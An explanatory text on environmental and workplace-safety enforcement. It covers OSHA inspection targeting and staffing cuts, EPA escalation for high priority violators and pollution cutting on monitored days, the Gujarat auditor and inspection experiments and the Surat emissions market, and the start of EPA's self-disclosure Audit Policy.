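As of June 2026, OSHA had not replaced the plan that took effect in May 2025, according to its *Directives Search*. The plan applies to workplaces outside construction with at least 20 employees and expires in May 2027 unless OSHA replaces it sooner. OSHA justifies continuing the programme on the grounds that its inspections found more violations per visit than other programmed inspections outside construction, although the rate of serious violations was similar. These figures measure compliance and don't show how many injuries the visits prevented.

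A workplace now comes off the list for three years after a comprehensive inspection. Members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers for their safety efforts, are exempt while they take part. OSHA reports that members' injury rates are far below average, but Levine points out that employers need a below-average rate to join and stay in.

The number of OSHA inspectors also fell, from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). OSHA carried out 30,283 inspections in fiscal 2025. It planned 31% fewer (20,855) for fiscal 2026 and plans 22,040 for fiscal 2027.

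The reduction is mostly in programmed inspections, because OSHA still has to respond to deaths, severe injuries and complaints. It expects 70% to 80% of its inspections in fiscal 2027 to be unprogrammed, up from 54% in fiscal 2025. That would leave about 4,400 to 6,600 programmed inspections, less than half the 2025 number. Firms with no complaints or severe injuries will therefore be even less likely to be inspected.

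Congress also bars OSHA, in most cases, from making programmed safety inspections of employers with 10 or fewer workers in industries with below-average injury rates. The Labor Department's inspector general warned in September 2026 that OSHA might have made nearly 500 such inspections over 14 months. OSHA reviewed 27 of the cases and found that four met none of the legal exceptions. Officials blamed coding errors for the other 23. The inspector general concluded that OSHA lacked adequate controls over the accuracy of its inspection data, which it uses to run its enforcement programmes.

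For fiscal 2027, OSHA has requested another $6.5 million for artificial intelligence and data analysis, partly to direct its outreach and resources better. It also plans to evaluate the programmes that choose workplaces by their past injuries.

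## Repeat violators and scheduled monitors under the US Clean Air Act

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts enforce the Clean Air Act, which limits pollution from factories, refineries, power stations and other sources. Like OSHA, they inspect some plants more often because of their records. OSHA's lists rank workplaces by injuries, while EPA selects plants mainly by past violations. It inspects those plants more often and fines them more heavily until they have fixed what was wrong.

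### Why plants comply when fines are small

American plants have long obeyed environmental rules much of the time, and more often than the expected penalties would suggest. *Regulatory dealing*, an economics paper, notes that the EPA rarely pursues the violators it finds, and that those it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying.

The economist Winston Harrington proposed an answer in 1988. In his model, the regulator inspects one group of plants rarely and fines them lightly, and inspects a second group often and fines them heavily. A plant caught breaking the rules in the first group moves to the second. A plant that passes an inspection in the second group has a chance of moving back.

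Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory with these numbers, among others:

| | Light group | Heavy group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught violating | 50 | 300 |
| Cost of complying each period | 200 | 200 |
| Effect of an inspection | Violators move to the heavy group | Compliant plants have a 90% chance of moving back |

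In the heavy group, the expected fine is 150, so a plant that looked only one period ahead would rather violate than pay 200 to comply. But complying also gives it a 45% chance of returning to the light group, where violating costs an average of only 10 a period in fines. In the experiment, each period had a 90% chance of being followed by another. A plant's expected total costs are then:

| Plan | Starting in the light group | Starting in the heavy group |
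|---|---|---|
| Always violate | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Violate in the light group, comply in the heavy group | 599 | 877 |
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The cheapest plan is to comply in the heavy group and violate in the light one. Getting back to the light group saves the plant almost 280, so a 45% chance of doing so is worth more than the extra 50 it costs to comply. Economists call this enforcement leverage.

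A plant following this plan spends about 31% of its time in the heavy group, and inspectors visit it in 29% of periods on average. If the regulator instead inspected every plant in 29% of periods and always charged the higher fine of 300, the expected fine would be about 88, and no plant with these costs would ever comply.

Leverage depends on plants having a realistic chance of leaving the heavy group. If a plant that passes an inspection there has only a 10% chance of leaving, complying costs it 1,737 in total, compared with 1,500 for always violating, so it stops complying. Cason and Gangadharan also mention a scheme with a third group that plants can never leave. The threat of being put in that group can greatly reduce violations, but if inspectors sometimes record violations that didn't happen, every plant eventually ends up in it.

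The model doesn't fully explain the puzzle. Plants with these costs comply only 31% of the time, and they cheat when they are in good standing. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold if firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation, in which EPA tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others.

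People also respond less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan's participants were 114 students, who earned more money if they chose well. With the numbers above, they should have complied every time in the heavy group and never in the light one, but they complied 63% and 11% of the time. Plant managers have more at stake than the students did, but they are less likely to know the exact odds.

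### High priority violators

EPA's version of the heavy group is its high priority violators, which are plants with especially serious or repeated violations. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated in *Escalation of Scrutiny* how much escalating plants to this status reduces pollution.

They describe an oil refinery in Texas that had committed only minor violations until 2011. During work to make the refinery more efficient, a valve that should have been open was closed. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012 it had another small release like its earlier ones, but its new status doubled the fine. After several more releases, the refinery made two investments in pollution control and monitoring and returned to normal treatment in 2013.

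A high priority violator faces more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing its violations. It keeps that status until it has resolved all of them, including minor ones that would not have triggered the status. For some years EPA also kept a watch list of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. Reporters obtained and published the list, which seems to have brought pressure from local politicians and environmental groups. EPA abolished the watch list in 2014 and narrowed the criteria for high priority violator status.

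The researchers used records of 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. Plants were in compliance in 95.6% of quarters, and only 4.2% of plants were ever high priority violators. Blundell and colleagues report these averages for each quarter:

| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
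| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Average fine, counting quarters without one | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of investing in pollution control | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

High priority violators pay about 13 times as much in fines as regular violators, although their pollution does only about 1.7 times as much damage. Fines therefore rise much faster than harm, as they should under Harrington's model.

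These averages don't prove that high priority violator status causes plants to invest, because plants with that status have bigger problems to fix and can't leave it until they fix them. To separate the effect of the fines from these differences, the researchers needed a model of how plants decide whether to invest.

### When a plant decides to invest

In the model of Blundell and colleagues, the regulator decides each quarter whether to inspect a plant, and then whether to record a violation, impose a fine or change the plant's status. A plant that is out of compliance then decides whether to invest in pollution control. It invests if

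cost of investing < expected future enforcement costs if it waits − expected future enforcement costs if it invests.

Enforcement costs include fines, the disruption of inspections, and any other burden of violations or high priority status. Investment doesn't always restore compliance. Of the high priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, 49% returned to compliance, 26% became regular violators and 25% remained high priority violators. All of those that hadn't invested remained high priority violators.

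The researchers inferred plants' costs from their choices. If plants tend to invest only when doing so saves them at least $450,000 in expected fines, then investing must be about as costly to them as a $450,000 fine. Fines escalate more steeply in some regions and industries, and inspections in others, which helped the researchers estimate the burden of each separately.

They estimated that plants fall into several types with different costs. For the most common type, about 44% of plants, investing costs as much as a $450,000 fine, an inspection as much as a $37,400 fine, and each quarter in high priority status as much as a $5,600 fine. For the second most common type, 17% of plants, investing costs as much as a fine of about $218,000, and each quarter in high priority status as much as a $38,500 fine. These plants seem to benefit from inspections, perhaps because inspectors point out problems.

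Together with the averages in the table, these figures imply that enforcement costs a plant of the most common type very roughly $25,000 more per quarter when it is a high priority violator than when it is in compliance. Inspections account for nearly half of that difference. A successful investment would pay for itself in four or five years, so the plant has a reason to invest even though its average fine is tiny compared with the cost of the investment.

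The true costs in dollars are probably higher, because a fine can also bring legal bills and damage a plant's reputation. In a survey the researchers cite, plants that bought air pollution equipment spent an average of $1.1 million on it. If an investment costs that much, each dollar of fines costs a plant about $2.40.

### Removing the escalation

Blundell and colleagues then simulated what would happen if EPA fined regular and high priority violators equally within each region, industry and level of potential harm. In one simulation they kept total fines the same as now, and in another they kept pollution damages the same.

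| | Escalating fines | Equal fines, same total | Equal fines, same pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in compliance | 95.1% | 66.7% | 94.5% |
| High priority violators | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% |
| Chance of an inspection each quarter | 9.4% | 20.5% | 9.9% |
| Average fines per plant each quarter | $320 | $320 | $1,980 |
| Pollution damages per plant each quarter | $1.53 million | $4.04 million | $1.53 million |

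Without escalation, pollution damages would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To prevent that rise, EPA would have to collect about six times as much in fines.

In the first simulation, the share of plants investing each quarter falls only slightly, from 0.54% to 0.47%, but many more plants need to invest. Among plants out of compliance, the share investing each quarter drops from about 11% to 1.4%. Plants with serious violations have little reason to invest quickly, so they accumulate in high priority status.

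According to the same model, making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce pollution damages by only 3.3%.

The 164% figure depends on several assumptions and is imprecise even if the model is right. Its standard error implies a rough 95% range from an increase of about 10% to more than 300%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the third of plants that become high priority violators in the simulation would pollute as much as today's high priority violators in similar circumstances. The researchers used average pollution for plants of each status because they lacked detailed emissions data for most plants and quarters. Among utilities, high priority violators do an average of $97 million of damage a quarter, compared with $15 million for compliant plants. Some of that gap probably exists because the violators are larger or burn dirtier fuel, and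 so would pollute heavily whatever their status. If so, the 164% estimate is too high.

The simulation also removes the other burdens of high priority status, such as bad publicity, along with the higher fines. But it keeps the inspection rules, so violators still receive extra visits, and the result doesn't measure the value of targeting inspections at repeat violators. The researchers left these rules unchanged because they couldn't tell how changing them would affect the violations that are discovered.

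The model also assumes that plants know the odds of inspections, fines and changes of status, and that a plant's region, industry, potential harm, current status and recent history are enough to predict those odds. It further assumes that the plants in the data had settled into a stable pattern under the existing rules.

Other simplifications probably make the estimate too low. Plants in compliance make no decisions in the model, so they can't take precautions to avoid a first violation. The data also leave out small improvements, such as better maintenance, which plants might neglect if fines didn't escalate.

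The researchers inferred investment mostly from regulators' records that a plant had resolved a problem, which a plant might do only on paper. However, they compared these records with Texas data on changes in pollution control equipment, and the two matched well. This makes the study better evidence of real investment than a count of violations would be. It supports the view that escalating fines get violators to clean up more cheaply than flat ones, but not any precise figure for the benefit.

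### How a fine affects other plants

Blundell and colleagues model each plant separately, but a plant can also learn from what happens to others. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied this general deterrence using pulp and paper mills' violations of water pollution limits. An additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills was almost as strong as on the fined mill.

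The workplace inspection studies couldn't detect this kind of effect, which can be much larger than the effect on the offender. Suppose a state has 20 mills, each with a 3% chance of a violation every month, so that together they commit about seven a year. If fining one mill cut violations by two-thirds across the state, it would prevent nearly five a year. The fined mill would account for only about a quarter of one prevented violation.

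Shimshack and Ward attribute the result to the regulator's reputation. Other mills can't observe how strict a regulator intends to be, so they treat a fine against one mill as evidence that it will punish them too. This fits an industry with few plants, whose managers are likely to hear about one another's fines. It may fit less well in industries with thousands of small firms. Mills measure and report their own discharges, so some of the decline could be in reported rather than actual discharges.

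A 2008 study by Shimshack and Ward, cited by Blundell and colleagues, found that more enforcement can also lead plants that already obey the law to cut their emissions further below the legal limit.

This makes sense if a plant can't fully control its emissions. Suppose the limit is 100 and monthly emissions have a standard deviation of 15. A plant that aims for an average of 70 will exceed the limit about 2% of the time. If it comes to expect higher fines, it might aim for 55 and exceed the limit about 0.1% of the time. Some equipment also removes several pollutants, so a plant that installs it to meet one limit ends up well below another. In both cases pollution falls even though the plant was already compliant, and a study that counted only violations would miss most of the benefit.

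### Cleaner air on monitored days

Plants and cities can also respond to enforcement by reducing pollution only when someone is measuring it. The Clean Air Act limits pollutant levels in each area's air as well as emissions from individual plants, and state and local agencies run monitors to check whether areas comply. If an area fails, its factories may have to install expensive cleaner technology. Many monitors have taken readings only once every six days, on dates anyone could know in advance.

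Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare levels of aerosols, the fine particles suspended in the air, over the same areas on monitored days and on the five unmonitored days in between. These measurements don't depend on whether the ground monitor is running.

Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days, according to a press article reproduced in Law in Action's *When the Cat’s Away the Mice Pollute*. If pollution is 100 on unmonitored days, it is 98.4 on monitored days and the true average is 99.7. Monitored-day readings therefore understate average pollution by about 1.3%.

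That is a small error for most areas, but it could matter in an area close to the legal limit. The change at individual sources may also be much larger. If a group of factories produces a tenth of an area's particles, it would have to cut its emissions by 16% on monitored days to lower the total by 1.6%.

Differences in traffic and factory output between weekdays and weekends can't explain the gap, because a monitor that runs every sixth day runs on each day of the week equally often over 42 days. There is also no reason for the weather to follow a six-day schedule. And because the satellite measured the air independently, the gap can't come from operators tampering with monitors or discarding bad readings. But satellites measure particles through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so the gap in the air people breathe may be larger or smaller.

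It is less clear who reduced the pollution. Zou found that the gap was widest during periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. Warnings should follow high pollution, so issuing more on the cleaner days is hard to explain unless officials were considering the monitoring schedule. Zou takes this as a sign that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

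Industry probably played a part too. The American Economic Association, which published the study, reports that the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of mining and wood product manufacturing. Both industries could plausibly postpone some dusty or smoky work by a day, though the pattern doesn't identify particular plants.

The reductions on monitored days were real, and somebody had to spend money or effort on them. But they occurred on only one day in six, and they made the air look cleaner in the official record than it was. This is close to paper compliance, even though nobody necessarily falsified a document.

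Regulators could prevent this by monitoring every day, which costs more, or by choosing the days at random and keeping them secret. A secret schedule would need no extra samples, but someone at the monitoring agency would have to know it and might tell others. Predictable schedules have continued since Zou's study. The EPA's inspector general describes sites that operate every three, six or 12 days (EPA OIG, 2025).

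### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

EPA presents its recent enforcement as unusually strong. Its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) lists nearly 8,300 inspections under all the laws the agency enforces in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the second-highest number in eight years. EPA also concluded 2,127 civil cases, the most in nine years, and imposed more than $652 million in civil penalties.

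About $600 million of those penalties came from three settlements over illegal imports of vehicles and engines. The largest, $525 million, was with the truck maker Hino, which had falsified emissions data for years and concealed software that affected its engines' pollution controls. The other cases brought in about $50 million, an average of roughly $25,000 each.

Sellers, Nost and colleagues (2026) dispute the EPA's account in *EPA’s Enforcement Report Press Release*. They write for EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data and is critical of the Trump administration. Using the EPA's public database, they compared late January through December 2024 with the same period in 2025 to separate the work of the two administrations. Clean Air Act inspections fell by 12%, from 1,897 to 1,662.

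Concluded cases are a poor guide to current enforcement effort because they can take years. Sellers and colleagues traced 947 air pollution cases that EPA concluded in the first year of the second Trump administration, and 87% relied on inspections from before it took office. Bogardus (2026) reports in *Trump EPA touts enforcement, ex-staffers credit Biden* that former officials also credited the previous administration for the results.

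Penalties changed more than inspections did. EPA began 1,823 administrative cases, which it handles without going to court, in the administration's first year, up from 1,246 in the previous administration's last year. But of the cases it both began and settled within the year, 71% ended without a penalty, up from 18%. Total fines in those cases fell from $60.3 million to $21.6 million. EPA also filed 57 fewer cases in court.

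A change in the mix of cases may explain part of the increase in settlements without penalties. In fiscal 2025, for example, EPA concluded more than 300 cases about water systems' pipe inventories, and missing paperwork of that kind may often bring no fine. But a change in the mix would not by itself explain why total fines fell by almost two-thirds while the number of new cases rose.

If Shimshack and Ward's results still apply, fewer fines will weaken compliance both at violating plants that EPA does not fine and at plants it never visits. In Blundell and colleagues' model, smaller penalties for repeat violators would also give them less reason to invest. Neither study allows a reliable forecast, partly because state agencies do much of the enforcement and may not follow the federal trend.

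In *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*, Aldhous (September 2026) reported that critics feared EPA's retreat would have lasting effects on public health. Counts of inspections and fines can't confirm or refute that. The effect on emissions may take years to measure, because the national inventory that Blundell and colleagues used records plants' emissions only every three years.

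## Pollution inspectors and auditors in Gujarat: two field experiments

Gujarat, a state in western India, has about 5% of the country's people, 19% of its manufacturing output and three of its five most polluted rivers. The state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), oversees about 20,000 plants. From 2009 to 2011, GPCB and a team of economists ran two experiments at the same time. In one, they changed who chose and paid the private auditors that measure plants' pollution. In the other, they sent GPCB's inspectors to randomly chosen plants more often.

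### Audits that plants buy for themselves

Indian law limits the concentration of pollutants in a plant's smoke and wastewater. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) enforces these limits mainly by sending warnings and, in serious cases, by the blunter means of ordering a plant to close or having its water and electricity cut off. In the year before the experiments, GPCB had the water or power cut off at least once at about one in ten plants in the auditing experiment.

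In 1996 the Gujarat High Court, which thought inspections were failing, ordered highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the plant and GPCB. The scheme has some safeguards. For example, a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and GPCB can decertify auditors who file false reports.

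According to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) considered plants' audit reports too inaccurate to use, so its review of them was mostly a formality. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because GPCB did nothing with them, and lost. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000. At the average price, many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

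A plant could meet the legal requirement by buying a cheap audit, and auditors known for leniency attracted more customers. The same conflict of interest exists wherever firms choose and pay their own auditors. Firms often do so in food safety, where auditors have passed plants that turned out to be unsafe.

### New rules for half the plants

The auditing experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

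- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

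Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors there had no warning, so the researchers could compare reported with measured pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, because auditors who made up readings had no need to make them especially low.

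Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore came from firms changing their behaviour and didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

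### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. To isolate the effect of the auditing rules, they left out plants that had received extra inspections in the other experiment. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For one pollutant, biochemical oxygen demand (a measure of how much oxygen wastewater removes from a river), 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit is 30, and the average was 191 at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment.

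Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. The share of readings within the limits was 57% and rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that chance could explain. The dirtiest plants seem to have made large cuts, while plants near the limit did little to reduce their pollution.

GPCB's penalties probably explain this pattern, because they made an honest audit a serious threat only to extreme polluters. When GPCB acted against plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of its actions were closure warnings or disconnections, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

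The evidence for lower pollution is weaker than the evidence for more honest reporting, because the average reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was only marginally significant. They think the extreme readings were real, since the same plants had long records of violations.

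They also tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The cost figure includes pollution control equipment but not the expense of running it, which may be large.

### Why the parts can't be separated

Each plant under the new rules got all three changes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the repeat readings. The sample was too small to test each change on its own.

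Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If the colleges repeated readings but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid less than the measurements cost, they would have little reason to take them.

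Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new rules, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time.

Repeat readings alone also seem to have made auditors more accurate. When auditors learned that colleges had begun to recheck plants still under the old rules, they reported more accurately at those plants, even though the plants still paid them. This evidence is tentative because the researchers did not choose all of those plants at random.

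GPCB adopted much of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by a funder of the research, GPCB approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 with random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors. The experiment lasted only two years, so it can't show whether audits would stay reliable under such a system. Plants and auditors might eventually find ways to influence the people who do the rechecking.

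### Twice as many inspections

Making audits more honest helped because it gave GPCB better information about extreme polluters. GPCB could also seek that information by sending its own inspectors more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* at 960 plants, including the 473 in the auditing experiment.

Half of the plants received extra inspections. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre involved in the project, each of these plants was certain of a visit in the first quarter and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. In the year before the experiment, the plants had averaged about 1.2 visits.

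The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspection reports came from plants in the extra-inspection group. In their supplement to the 2018 paper, Duflo and colleagues found no sign that GPCB treated the two groups differently once it had an inspector's findings.

Doubling the inspections slightly increased the number of plants that complied, mainly because some that would have been just over the limit moved just under it. Average pollution hardly changed. Among plants that had not also received a letter reminding them of the limits, it fell by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.17. The letters had no significant effect either.

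Most plants have installed the pollution controls that GPCB requires, so lack of equipment doesn't explain this result. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* reports that the equipment cuts pollution sharply when plants use it, but that the extra inspections induced few plants to do so. As in Polinsky and Shavell's scrubber problem, an inspector who visits for about half an hour a couple of times a year learns little about whether a plant normally runs its equipment.

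### Inspectors already knew the worst plants

The extra inspections found many more plants slightly over the pollution limits, but no additional plants at five or ten times the limits. GPCB was already visiting those extreme polluters often. When GPCB chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

Because GPCB mostly penalised extreme polluters, an extra visit to an ordinary plant was a weak threat. Suppose a visit leads to closure 1% of the time at a plant slightly over the limit and 10% of the time at an extreme polluter. A second visit each year raises the first plant's yearly chance of closure from 1% to 2%. At the extreme polluter, an eleventh visit raises it from 65% to 69%. That is a larger increase, but a random draw rarely picks such a plant.

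A serious case can take a lot of work, which limits how many such cases an agency with few staff can pursue. GPCB inspected one plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment 16 days later. GPCB inspected it twice more within a week, ordered it to close again in May, and lifted the order in June after the plant had changed its production process.

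Duflo and colleagues built a model to estimate the value of letting GPCB choose which plants to inspect. In the model, the regulator sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and decides which plants to inspect, and plants decide whether to run their equipment. The researchers used the experiment to estimate how plants respond to inspections. In their simulations, the inspections that GPCB assigned itself reduced pollution by three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

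Duflo and colleagues found that GPCB had poor information about its plants and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. But even a rough idea of which plants are worst is very useful when only those plants face a costly penalty.

### Discretion compared with a statistical rule

Johnson, Levine and Toffel found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing sites with a statistical rule. This is consistent with the Gujarat result, because OSHA had been choosing sites largely by lottery among workplaces with high past injury rates. In both countries, choosing sites with better information worked better than choosing them at random. Neither study compared inspectors' judgement with a statistical rule.

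The regulators also had different information. GPCB's inspectors returned to the same plants and could remember what they had found, while OSHA's software used injury rates that were about two years old. But OSHA had fairly reliable records for building a statistical rule, whereas much of the data in Gujarat's audit reports was made up. An algorithm trained on those reports would have predicted that most plants were just below the pollution limit.

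Finding the extreme polluters is more important in Gujarat than it would be under a system with smaller, more frequent penalties, because a visit to a moderate polluter there usually led to nothing worse than a letter or a citation. An OSHA inspector, by contrast, can make an employer fix a hazard even if the fine is small, so a visit to a moderately dangerous workplace can still prevent injuries.

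The American and Gujarat estimates of the gains from better targeting aren't directly comparable either. The American estimate is for injuries, while the Gujarat estimate is for pollution cuts and depends more heavily on a model of how plants and the regulator behave.

### Favouritism and bribery

The model assumes that GPCB chooses inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. But inspectors who can choose which plants to visit may have other aims, such as sparing a friend's factory or threatening a plant with repeated visits until it pays them. J-PAL cites the temptation to pursue personal goals as a reason for fixed rules.

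Some evidence suggests that GPCB's inspectors were at least partly doing their job. The inspections they chose found more extreme violators than the random ones, and GPCB penalized firms more severely as their recorded pollution rose. An agency that mainly protected favoured firms would probably not produce either pattern.

Neither fact rules out bribery. A corrupt inspector would also want to visit the dirtiest plants, because they have the most to lose from an honest reading. The penalties followed readings that inspectors had recorded themselves, so a plant that paid for a low reading would look clean. The colleges' repeat readings tested the honesty of the private auditors, but not that of GPCB's staff.

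In Punjab, another Indian state, the pollution board monitored plants in dirty industries more strictly, as it should, but was less strict with plants owned by more profitable firms. Those firms may have had more influence, or the board may have had good reasons to trust them.

A regulator could keep most of the benefit of discretion and still limit its abuse by letting inspectors choose most of their visits while a separate team repeats a random sample of their readings and visits some of the plants they ignored. Similar repeat readings exposed the false audits, but the Gujarat experiments did not test them on inspectors.

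### Continuous monitors and an emissions market

Better information about ordinary polluters is of little use if the regulator can't penalise them. In 2014, India's central pollution regulator ordered large plants in 17 industries to install monitors that measure emissions continuously and send it the readings, so a plant can't clean up just for the day of a visit. But under the existing rules, a state board can use the readings only to decide which plants to inspect, not as the legal basis for a penalty.

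*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that combined continuous monitors with more graduated penalties. GPCB required 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat to install monitors. It then randomly placed 162 in a market for particle emissions and left the other 156 under the old rules.

GPCB capped the plants' total emissions and issued permits to match. It gave away 80% of the permits and auctioned the rest, and plants could then trade them. At the end of each four-to-six-week period, plants without enough permits to cover their emissions had to pay a fine based on the shortfall. Moderate polluters therefore had a reason to make small cuts in emissions, which they had largely lacked under the old penalties.

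Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. They held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of plants had met the old limits before the experiment. Greenstone and colleagues also estimated that the market made it 11% cheaper to reach a given level of emissions, because plants that could cut pollution cheaply made larger cuts.

Both groups had monitors, so the monitors alone can't explain the difference. Trading and better enforcement don't fully explain the market's effect either, because the cap turned out to be stricter than the old rules, and GPCB tightened it further when permit prices showed that compliance was cheap. A stricter conventional limit might also have reduced emissions if GPCB could have enforced it. The size of the estimate also depends on how the researchers filled in missing monitor data.

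The 66% figure suggests that the 2015 audit reform had not solved the compliance problem, since auditors were still checking plants under the old rules. The comparison is loose because the market covered larger plants than the earlier experiments, which also included water pollution.

Gujarat has since started to set up a second particle market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to SciDev.Net's *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*. Over half of more than 13,200 official pollution tests in Maharashtra between 2012 and 2018 exceeded the legal limits, according to an analysis cited by Sudarshan (2023). Mongabay India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) warns that other states may struggle to copy Surat's market because their pollution boards are weak. GPCB had spent about a decade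 working with the researchers on monitors, rules and a trading platform, and it fined plants that fell short in the first period.

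## Reduced fines for companies that report their own environmental violations

Gujarat requires its most polluting plants to buy an audit every year, but companies in the United States mostly decide for themselves whether to audit their environmental compliance. Those that do may find violations nobody else knew about. Since December 1995, EPA has offered a smaller fine, or none, to companies that report such violations and fix them. This is penalty mitigation for self-disclosure, which is when a firm voluntarily tells the regulator about a violation it found itself. EPA formally titled the scheme Incentives for Self-Policing, but officials and lawyers call it the Audit Policy.

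### What EPA waives and what it keeps

Civil fines under American environmental laws generally have two parts. One depends on how serious the violation was, which EPA calls its gravity. The other takes back the economic benefit, meaning whatever the company gained by not complying, such as the money it saved by buying a filter three years late. EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company meets nine conditions:

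- It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
- It didn't find the violation through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law already required.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.
- It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
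- The plant had no closely related violation in the past three years, and the company had no pattern of them across its plants in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and didn't breach an earlier order or settlement.
- The company cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first, perhaps because an employee found the violation by accident, gets a 75% reduction in the gravity portion of the fine. EPA can still collect the economic benefit in either case. If a $100,000 fine consisted of $60,000 for gravity and $40,000 for economic benefit, the company would pay up to $40,000 with the full waiver and up to $55,000 with the partial one.

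EPA also doesn't recommend criminal prosecution of companies that meet the conditions, and since 1986 its policy has been not to routinely request audit reports. Otherwise, companies would have to worry that each audit might start an investigation.

The 21 days begin when any officer, director, employee or agent has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred. A supervisor's discovery therefore starts the clock even if head office does not learn of it until a month later. The original policy allowed 10 days. EPA extended the deadline in 2000 and also changed the rules for companies with several plants or newly acquired ones, as FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin* describes. Separate versions of the policy cover businesses with up to 100 employees and, since 2008, new owners who want to clean up violations they inherited, according to EPA (2021).

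### Two arguments for forgiving a confession

A company that searches for its own violations creates evidence against itself. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, modelled this problem for employee crimes for which the company is liable. Closer monitoring lowers the company's expected fines because employees break the law less often, but it also raises them because the government becomes more likely to discover the violations that still happen.

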